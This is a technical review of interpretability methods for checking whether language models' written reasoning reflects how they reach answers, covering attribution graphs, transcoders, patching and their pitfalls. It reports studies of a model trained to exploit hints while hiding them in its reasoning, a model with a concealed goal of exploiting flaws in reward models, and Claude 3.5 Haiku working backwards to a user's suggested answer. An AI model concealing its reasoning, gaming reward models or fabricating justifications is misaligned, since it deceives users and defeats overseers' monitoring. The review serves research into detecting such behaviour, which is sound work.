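Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each position separately and adds connections between positions. For each pair of positions, it replaces one query, key or value, recalculates the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient only to estimate how that output affects the answer. This should help with heads that give nearly all their attention to one token, since the estimate doesn't depend on a gradient through the attention weights. On a task about choosing a plausible end year for a war, the method matched the circuit faithfulness of the standard method with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

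Haklay and colleagues handle texts of different lengths by grouping tokens into labelled spans. A hinted question might have spans for the question, the hint, each reasoning step and the closing phrase. Every path from the hint to the answer would then either pass through a span of the trace or avoid them all. But Haklay and colleagues tested only short prompts, and the spans must appear in the same order in every example, so the method cannot compare traces that backtrack at different points. It also adds up scores within each span, so positive and negative effects could cancel inside a long reasoning step. Short spans, such as one for the result of each step, would reduce this risk.

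### No path-level map of an unfaithful trace

No published study seems to have mapped an unfaithful trace connection by connection. Dutta and colleagues probably did the closest work on separate routes. They found that Llama-2 7B collects answer tokens from the worked examples, the question and its own trace, and that its use of the trace varies between parts of the task. Macar and colleagues studied unfaithful traces, but only through the text.

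*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to detect unfaithful traces. The method traces a small graph of internal features for each sentence, compresses it into a vector, and compares the sequence of vectors with one built from the model's hidden states for the same sentences. A large mismatch counts as evidence that the trace is unfaithful. The method performed better than earlier detectors on four datasets, but it gives each trace a score and doesn't identify the route that produced the answer.

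One likely reason for the gap is the amount of work involved. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes circuit tracing as able to tell faithful computation from rationalization, but too labour-intensive for more than individual examples. The small skip-step networks that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained would be an easier place to start, because their chains are short enough for a researcher to patch the connections directly, without approximation.

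## Attribution graphs: tracing features from the prompt to the answer

Path patching can show that head 8.3 feeds head 20.5, but not what information passes between them. It could be the letter that the professor endorsed, or only the fact that the prompt mentions a professor. Attribution graphs are meant to identify this information. Researchers draw each graph for one prompt and one output token. The nodes stand for recognisable pieces of information, such as a number in the user's message, and the arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. One such graph, for a single number in a trace by Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the closest thing to a map of an unfaithful trace.

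### Replacing MLP layers with readable features

MLP layers are the main obstacle. Each contains thousands of units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are easier to read than neurons, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. However, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing features through an MLP layer therefore tends to produce an unmanageably large circuit.

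A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output while keeping only a few features active at a time. It can replace the layer, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs activations.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They substituted the transcoder for the MLP layers to create what they call a replacement model. Because the replacement is imperfect, they added error nodes that make up the difference on each prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much the features miss. They kept the attention heads and fixed their attention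 weights at the values from the original run.

With fixed attention weights, one feature's effect on another is easy to calculate. Shen and colleagues give the weight of the arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its linear influence on the target. To find this influence, we take the vector that the source adds to the residual stream, follow it forward (through attention heads, if the target is at a later position) and measure how strongly the target responds to it. Suppose the user's "4" activates a feature at strength 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature. The arrow then has a weight of 1.5. If a feature for "5" adds 1.0 and an error node adds 0.5, the total is 3.0, of which half comes from the "4" and a sixth from something unexplained.

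An attribution graph shows what an attention head copies but treats the head's attention weights as fixed. If a hint redirects a head to a different sentence of the reasoning trace, the graph will include what the head copied from that sentence, but not the hint's role in directing it there. Path patching can detect that role by changing the head's query.

A complete graph is too big to read, so Lindsey and colleagues prune the weaker nodes and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. They checked the graph by inhibiting features in the real model, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model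 answer "Sacramento".

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to compare a faithful trace with two unfaithful ones. In the faithful trace, the model needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem. According to the graph, it got its result by taking the square root of 64, which is the calculation it wrote down.

The unfaithful traces were for a problem that required cos(23423), which the model can't calculate directly. In one version, the calculator case mentioned earlier, the model had no calculator and the graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the number seems to be a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They acknowledge that the model may have done some work the graph missed, for example by favouring numbers near 1 and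 −1, where the cosines of random angles are most common. A graph is generally much weaker evidence for the absence of a route than for its presence.

In the other version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would lead to the user's answer. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for "5" led to features for dividing 4 by 5, and these led the model to write 0.8, although the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755. The "5" came partly from the prompt and partly from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, which its written reasoning presents as a step towards that answer.

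The researchers inhibited each group of features in turn. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8, and inhibiting those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made the response less likely to begin with 8. Inhibiting any group also weakened the groups downstream of it. This weakening is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method holds the layers before a chosen point at the values the graph predicts, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues say they trust changes in the model's output most.

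They also varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote a trace that ended at the suggested answer. On the square root problem, it always calculated √64 as 8 and reached the right result, despite some second-guessing. This test is probably the best evidence of the three because it doesn't depend on the transcoder. It could have been run without a graph, but the graph shows where in the trace the suggestion took effect and which arithmetic the model used.

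These tests explain the 0.8 better than they explain the final 4. Barez and colleagues say the written steps had little effect on the answer in this case, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The model may have multiplied the written 0.8 by 5 to get 4, in which case the user's suggestion affected the answer through the written steps. Or it may have copied the user's 4 directly. A graph for the final token, or a run with 0.8 changed to 0.6 in the text, would help distinguish between these explanations.

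Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer. They suspect that features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or to using hints are involved, but the method doesn't trace the causes of attention. This seems to be the most serious gap for studying unfaithful traces. Both problems came with a suggested answer, but the model built its reasoning around the suggestion in only one of them, and researchers would most like to know why.

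The three cases are also a favourable selection. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they analysed these three with a clear guess about what they would find. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from trying to fully decompose models towards work with more immediate uses in safety. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better at this than earlier Claude models.

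### Classifiers that use the shape of the graph

A person has to interpret each graph, and a 200-token trace has 200 of them, so some researchers have trained classifiers on the graphs' measurable properties. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used this approach to detect incorrect reasoning steps, and called their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built a graph for each reasoning step. They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely they connect. Finally, they trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

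They tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, where a larger language model labelled the steps. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The baselines are ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or hidden states, including two probes.

| Tested on | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on either of the other tasks | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
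| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.458 or 0.616 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.551 or 0.696 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.444 or 0.570 | 0.626 |

CRV beat every method it was compared with when tested on the task it was trained on, but it did worse than chance in two of the six transfers between tasks. Training it on all three tasks together kept most of its performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, although its Boolean score fell to 0.652. The classifier therefore seems to learn signs of error specific to each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

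Errors were also rare, so even a verifier with a good AUC can flag far more correct steps than wrong ones. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of the errors, CRV had to flag 79% of the correct steps too. At those rates, in 100,000 steps it would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier and present it as a scientific instrument.

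CRV helped the researchers correct an arithmetic error. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the remaining 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and got the correct answer, 147.

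The example also shows why detecting errors differs from detecting unfaithfulness. Judging from the text, the wrong answer followed from the written steps. If a model wrote perfect steps but copied its answer from the user, its reasoning would be unfaithful even though the steps contained no errors, and CRV isn't trained to detect that.

CIE-Scorer, the method by Shen and colleagues, does target unfaithfulness. It reuses the CRV transcoders but saves computation by selecting a few tokens in each sentence, where the model was uncertain and a different token would change both the sentence and what the model predicts next. The method traces each sentence's graph back from the last selected token and takes the hidden states for the comparison from layer 15.

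The training and test data were traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The main results table gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedical questions) | 78.0% | 70.2% |

A second table, which reports results with parts of the method removed, gives 78.0% for AQuA and 77.0% for HLE-Bio. One of the two tables appears to have the wrong headings for these datasets, probably the second, since the gains quoted in the text mostly fit the main table. It is therefore unclear which dataset's results worsened most when, for instance, the researchers selected tokens by uncertainty alone. The text also gives the accuracy gain on AQuA as 5.4 points, but the main table shows a lead of only 3.3 points over the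 best rival.

A bigger problem is that Shen and colleagues interpret the score as a mismatch between the model's internal computation and the reasoning it displays, but the "displayed" side consists of hidden states, which are also internal. Training then pushes the score up for traces labeled unfaithful and down for the rest. The method could learn to do this from anything that correlates with the labels, including the topic or style of the trace. The labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so high accuracy shows only that the method often agrees with human annotators, not that it detects a bypass. Traces with a known cause, such as planted hints, would be a better test.

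### A model trained to use hints without mentioning them

Singhal and Kumar deliberately created such a cause in *Believe it or Not* (ICML 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions the hints. The trained model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without.

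They then looked for what the training had changed. They applied cross-layer transcoders already built for the original Gemma model to the trained one and measured where the transcoders failed to reproduce its activations. A transcoder fitted to the original model should do badly wherever the trained model computes something new. The largest failures were in layers 20 to 23. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, were active on every prompt they tested in the trained model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar propose them as candidates for a circuit that hides the use of hints.

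They also argue that the hiding mechanism is "content-agnostic", meaning that it conceals the hint regardless of its content. They consider this proven because the pattern of transcoder failures was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971.

The claim doesn't survive another of their own figures. The part of the change specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, which also includes harmless changes in format. Both hint conditions share all of the rest. If the shared part varies ten times as much as the hint-specific part, and the hint-specific parts for correct and incorrect hints have nothing in common, the expected correlation is still

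$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

One would therefore expect a correlation of 0.971 from the format changes alone. To test the claim, the researchers would need to subtract the pattern for prompts without hints and correlate what remains. Even then, a high correlation might come from a mechanism that copies the hinted letter, since that mechanism should also work the same way for right and wrong hints. Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that the transcoders can't separate reading the hint from a change in format, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to have identified concealment.

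The same uncertainty applies to the two features that are always active. In a similar case, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder on the altered model. That model had a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and its training discouraged it from admitting this. One feature for these flaws was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Inhibiting it and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. So a feature that is active everywhere can still affect a model's output, but finding out whether it does takes an intervention. Singhal and Kumar's model would be well suited to one because its original version is available for comparison.

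### Patching features between prompts

Sparse features can also be swapped between runs, like any other activation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* with two older open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K. They ran each model on a prompt with three worked solutions and on one with only the question. They then moved up to 256 features from the first run into the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. The log-probability rose consistently in the larger model but not in the smaller one. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models.

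But the researchers took these activations from the last token of the prompt, at layer 2 of 32 in the larger model, before either model had written a reasoning trace. The experiment therefore measures the effect of worked examples in the prompt, which might prepare a model to reason or just to produce a number. It can't show whether an answer depends on written steps.

Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much they differed between the two prompts, but in the larger model random features often worked better than the top-ranked ones, which is also puzzling. They take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. It may also mean that the swap itself contributes little to the measured effect. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so swapping a random handful should often change very little. Passing the activation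 through the autoencoder changes it slightly even without a swap, so a run that does only this would be a useful control. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt. If the swap mixes the two, feature 17 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 17 in the other.

### When a transcoder works differently from the model

Even a transcoder that predicts an MLP layer's output perfectly may get there by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a model that turns each number in a list into its absolute value:

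$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same two features for each position. Olah then added repeated copies of one input, $p$, to the training data, where $p$ has 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, memorising a case that the model itself processes like any other.

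This happens because the transcoder is trained to keep few features active, and one memorised feature can replace three general ones. The transcoder's output then matches the model's on $p$, but not when $p$ changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three positions. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input rises to 1.1, the right answer is (1.1, 1, 1), but this feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

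Olah's remedy uses this difference by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder might meet this requirement without learning the right features, by using ones that are barely active but have large weights. These affect the Jacobian but add little to the training loss. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model, where neurons serve several purposes and their Jacobian includes irrelevant detail. Olah presents this work as preliminary.

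Cross-layer transcoders can also merge several steps into one, an error that matters more for reasoning. Researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. In the real network, removing the second-layer neuron breaks the computation. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

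The training penalty encourages this because it penalizes each active feature but adds relatively little when that feature writes to more layers. The penalty for one feature writing equally to $N$ layers is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for writing to one, while the penalty for $N$ separate features would be about $N$ times as large.

Something similar may happen in real language models. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while those in per-layer graphs came about equally from all layers. The two kinds of graph also differed on how the model completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure lookup, but the per-layer graph also had general features for present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling". Steering them had a similar effect on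 an invented licence, so they are probably real. Still, nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer graph could contain steps that the model doesn't take.

Proposed remedies include penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to and letting it write only to the next few layers. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, separate penalties made little difference to how features spread across layers. For now, the practical course is to compare both kinds of transcoder and then break the suspected connection between layers in the real model. If the behaviour stops, the model needs the intermediate step, regardless of what the graph shows.

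Among the Claude 3.5 Haiku cases, these objections weaken the guessed cosine more than the backwards calculation. The graph for the backwards calculation includes an intermediate step, the division of 4 by 5, and a cross-layer transcoder would be more likely to omit a real step than to add a false one. If the model did calculate the cosine in several steps, the transcoder could have collapsed them into what looks like a guess. The researcher would then call the trace unfaithful because of a fault in the tool.

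### Using the model's own neurons

Neurons avoid this mismatch because they are part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons to trace circuits without a transcoder. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task. The paper also traced a circuit from a city to its state to the state's capital, as in the Dallas example.

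Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it adds to the residual stream. This is their reply to the old objection that neurons are too muddled to interpret. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts.

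The words "at once" matter because a neuron could still add different concepts in different contexts. Labels in a neuron graph would then have to be specific to the prompt, which is acceptable because an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

Size may be a greater difficulty. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that those sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23. To keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 active neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model predicts, so they don't contradict Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons, which control one narrow behaviour. A reasoning trace probably needs a number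 in between, because each token depends on grammar, format and subject matter as well as on the step being worked out.

Neurons could be especially useful for studying models like the one Singhal and Kumar trained. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron before and after further training, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison doesn't need a dictionary fitted to the old model, so new computation appears as a change in particular neurons instead of an unexplained error. A researcher could rank the neurons in layers 20 to 23 by how much they changed, then switch them off with and without a hint in the prompt. Switching off neurons that carry the hint should affect the output only when the prompt contains one, while switching off neurons that only affect the format should change the output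 in both conditions.

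## When the intervention changes the mechanism it is meant to measure

Editing a step, swapping an activation and switching off a neuron all depend on the rest of the network working as before. If the model responds to the change by taking its answer from somewhere else, the experiment measures that response instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. Kang and colleagues found signs of this in their addition traces, where the same written step looked mostly unused in one test and mostly used in another.

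### Changing one number in an addition trace

GPT-OSS-20B words its additions a little differently each time, so the researchers wrote 256 traces that differ only in their numbers. Each trace has the three additions described earlier and two closing statements. For 204 + 443, the additions give 604, 644 and 647, and the closing statements are that the sum is 647 and that the model should output only 647.

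In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the trace and recorded the next result the model wrote. The replacement came from a matching sum, which in this example was 204 + 243. This changed 604 to 404, so a model that relied on that number would write 444. The output followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average, and about half the time when the model only had to copy the total. They conclude that in the other half of these copying cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. This doesn't follow, because "644 + 3" was still in the trace and the model could have added it again.

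Their follow-up edits are more revealing. The number 604 appears twice, as the result of one addition and at the start of the next, and the total appears in both closing statements.

| What the researchers changed | Next output that followed the change |
|---|---|
| First 604 only | 9.4% |
| Second 604 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |
| Total in the last closing statement only | 0% |
| Total in both closing statements | 99.2% |

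A researcher who edited only the last statement would conclude that the answer does not depend on the trace, while one who edited both would conclude that it does. The second conclusion also needs care, because the last statement reads as an instruction. The 99.2% therefore shows that the model repeats a total it has seen twice, not that the additions produced that total.

When the two copies of 604 disagreed, the model usually took its number from somewhere else. The researchers then changed every relevant number in the worked steps except the second 604, and the output followed these changes 19.5% of the time. If the second 604 and the other steps were the only sources, this figure and the 21.1% should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 40.6%. The model therefore probably took its number from the question in most cases. This is good evidence of a direct route only in traces that contradict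 themselves.

### What the model writes after an error

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after an edit. The table completes the earlier figures for open and silent correction. Two people labeled 60 of the continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled all 3,072.

| What the model did | People's labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
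| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one cancelling step, an edit turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500, and the model then subtracted 325. Kang and colleagues count the first two kinds of continuation as reasoning and the last two as justification of an answer the model already had. The percentages are rough because the 60 continuations came from only five sums, and the researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched theirs on 57 of those same 60.

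A model that openly corrects the planted error may have redone the addition, or it may have detected that the step didn't lead to a total it had already worked out. Either way, it was reacting to the error, so what it wrote next is weak evidence about how it would have used the original step.

### Why swaps work best in layers 5 to 19

The third experiment is the layer-by-layer swap described earlier, using vectors from the matching sum. The output of the second addition mostly followed the swap only when it was made in layers 5 to 19. Swaps in late layers fail because later positions have already copied the number. The failures in early layers are more surprising, because nearly the whole network could still use the new number.

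Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers compare the number with the earlier text and mark any mismatch in the vector at that position. A vector swapped in at layer 2 still goes through this check, but one swapped in at layer 10 carries no mark because it comes from a run where the number matched the text. To test this, they replaced the vector at every layer up to a given one. If later positions detected the mismatch by reading the early layers directly, the output should have kept the original number throughout. Instead, it followed the swap at much the same layers as before, which suggests that the mark is in the vector itself.

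They also tried to remove the mark by subtracting a "doubt" vector, a direction that makes reasoning models backtrack more. This raised the share of outputs that followed a text edit from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited vectors was small and almost unrelated to the doubt vector, so subtracting it may make the model less prone to backtrack without removing the mark.

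The layer window may have a simpler explanation. A vector from another sum can also carry information about that sum's question, and by layer 10 it may carry enough for the output to follow the swap.

### Holding attention at its normal pattern

The fourth experiment avoids that problem because it brings in no numbers from another calculation. Researchers can freeze the attention weights at values from another run while the heads still copy information from the current text. If the model avoids an edited number by attending elsewhere, freezing the weights should prevent that.

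Kang and colleagues ran 20 more sums, each with and without an edit, and saved the attention weights. They then imposed these weights on the model as it processed edited versions of the original 256 traces. The table shows the results for the second addition.

| Attention while the model read the edited trace | Output that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
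| Frozen to patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |

If freezing alone made the model follow the edit, the last figure would have risen too. The comparison suggests that under ordinary attention the model takes the number mostly from the written step, and that editing the step shifts attention away from it. A trace that the model uses in ordinary runs can therefore look unused when edited.

This problem affects every test that plants a mistake and counts unchanged answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, for example, corrupts one step, removes the steps after it and lets the model continue. Across three models, the written steps constrained the continuation more tightly on tasks that were harder for the model, and the paper concludes that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. But models can also detect a corrupted step most readily on easy tasks, so the same pattern could appear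 even if they used their written steps equally on both.

The attention result of 73.3% is for one step of an easy task. Normal attention patterns generally raised the figure at other steps, but where the model first states the total, both kinds of frozen pattern lowered it. The researchers suggest that freezing damages several mechanisms there, and that more of the surviving ones lead to the original number. They repeated the text edits with other prompts and with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where most steps followed the edit almost always or almost never. However, they report the attention test for only one model and prompt.

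Freezing attention is also an intervention. It combines an edited number with attention patterns from texts that contained no error, a state the model would not reach by itself. The control doesn't fully cover this, because patterns from edited runs suit an edited text better. A narrower test would freeze only the attention weights from the answer position to the edited number. If that brought the figure back to around 73%, general damage would be a less likely explanation. The direction of the effect is convincing for this step, but its size is still uncertain.

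### Self-repair

Models can also compensate when a researcher removes a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do on the names task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this self-repair by layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose whatever they took from the replaced layer. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer,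 a later attention layer contributed more, and MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the score would appear from its total effect to add only about 0.6.

Self-repair makes whatever the researcher removes look less important than it is. If the researcher removes heads that read the trace, the trace looks less connected to the answer than it is. If the removed heads bypass the trace, the bypass looks weaker and the trace more connected. Signs of possible self-repair include a direct effect much larger than the total effect and a change in the output of later components. Path patching prevents the repair by holding those later components at their saved values. Removing the backup heads together with the main heads also works, once the researcher knows which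 heads are backups. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so their results don't identify the backup heads.

The direct effect has its own weakness, because layers partly cancel each other's contributions even in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the contributions of neighbouring layers. If both contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction grows with the earlier layer's contribution and is especially common on numbers and punctuation, which make up much of an arithmetic trace. A head that seems to add a lot to the answer may therefore lose part of its effect one layer later.

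### When either of two causes is enough

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains overdetermination with the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing them one at a time identifies neither as a cause. In self-repair, by contrast, the second cause takes effect only when the first is missing.

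For an easy sum, the written steps and the direct route might each be enough on its own, as in the earlier patching examples. Changing only the steps then makes the trace look less connected to the answer than it is. The typical sign is that changing either one alone has a small effect, while changing both has a large one. The two copies of 604 fit this pattern, but editing one copy also adds a contradiction, which a missing rock does not. Frozen attention helps to tell the cases apart. If both routes had been sufficient all along, restoring normal attention should not have made the output follow the edit so often, so the jump to 73.3% suggests that the model switched sources. The switch was probably partial, since the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the edited result.

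Mueller recommends removing components in combination, and also activating them on inputs where they are normally inactive. The number of combinations grows quickly, and the 288 heads in nine layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already form 41,328 pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, but if it starts from the components with the largest separate effects, it could miss exactly the pairs that matter. It seems safer to start from components that can produce the answer when activated alone. The problem may also be less common than the example implies. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions in these models usually add up and each has a measurable effect, which is another reason to measure logit differences and not just changed answers.

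A trace can also look more connected than it is. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A planted error works the same way when it prompts a correction that leads to the right answer. A map built by testing each link separately could show an unbroken path from a step to the answer even though changing the step doesn't change the answer, so researchers also need to test the whole path.

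### Dormant pathways

Patching can also create a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that turns its input $x$ into three values and then into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The third value carries the input to the output, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero but would affect the output if it were changed.

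For an input of 3, the values are (3, 0, 3), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first value, but the patch spreads the difference over both and gives (4, 1, 3). This switches on the second value, which no ordinary input does, and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Because that matches the output for an input of 5, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores its input.

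Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the names task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to change which name the model chose. Patching this direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output. This should not have changed the effect if the direction genuinely carried the information, but the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

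If an intervention at a trace position activated a dormant pathway, the trace would look more connected to the answer than it is. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction that changes the answer, because they may find one that combines an irrelevant difference in activations with a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical cases are artifacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. Researchers can accept either side's arguments and still run a simple check by comparing the learned direction with the whole vector at the same place.

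Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole vector at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region in six small models. The learned direction changed the output significantly more at 16,489 of them. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training that rewards larger effects selects such parts. When they trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

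Freezing attention is also useful here because some learned directions work by drawing attention to a position that the answer would otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention, they removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the whole vector's effect. Freezing therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a model's computation, although they used each run's own attention patterns, which is less disruptive than using patterns from other problems.

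### Activations outside the normal range

Dormant pathways are one consequence of giving a network activations it would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods create such activations, including patching with average differences and replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

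In one of their examples, inputs of class A give the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

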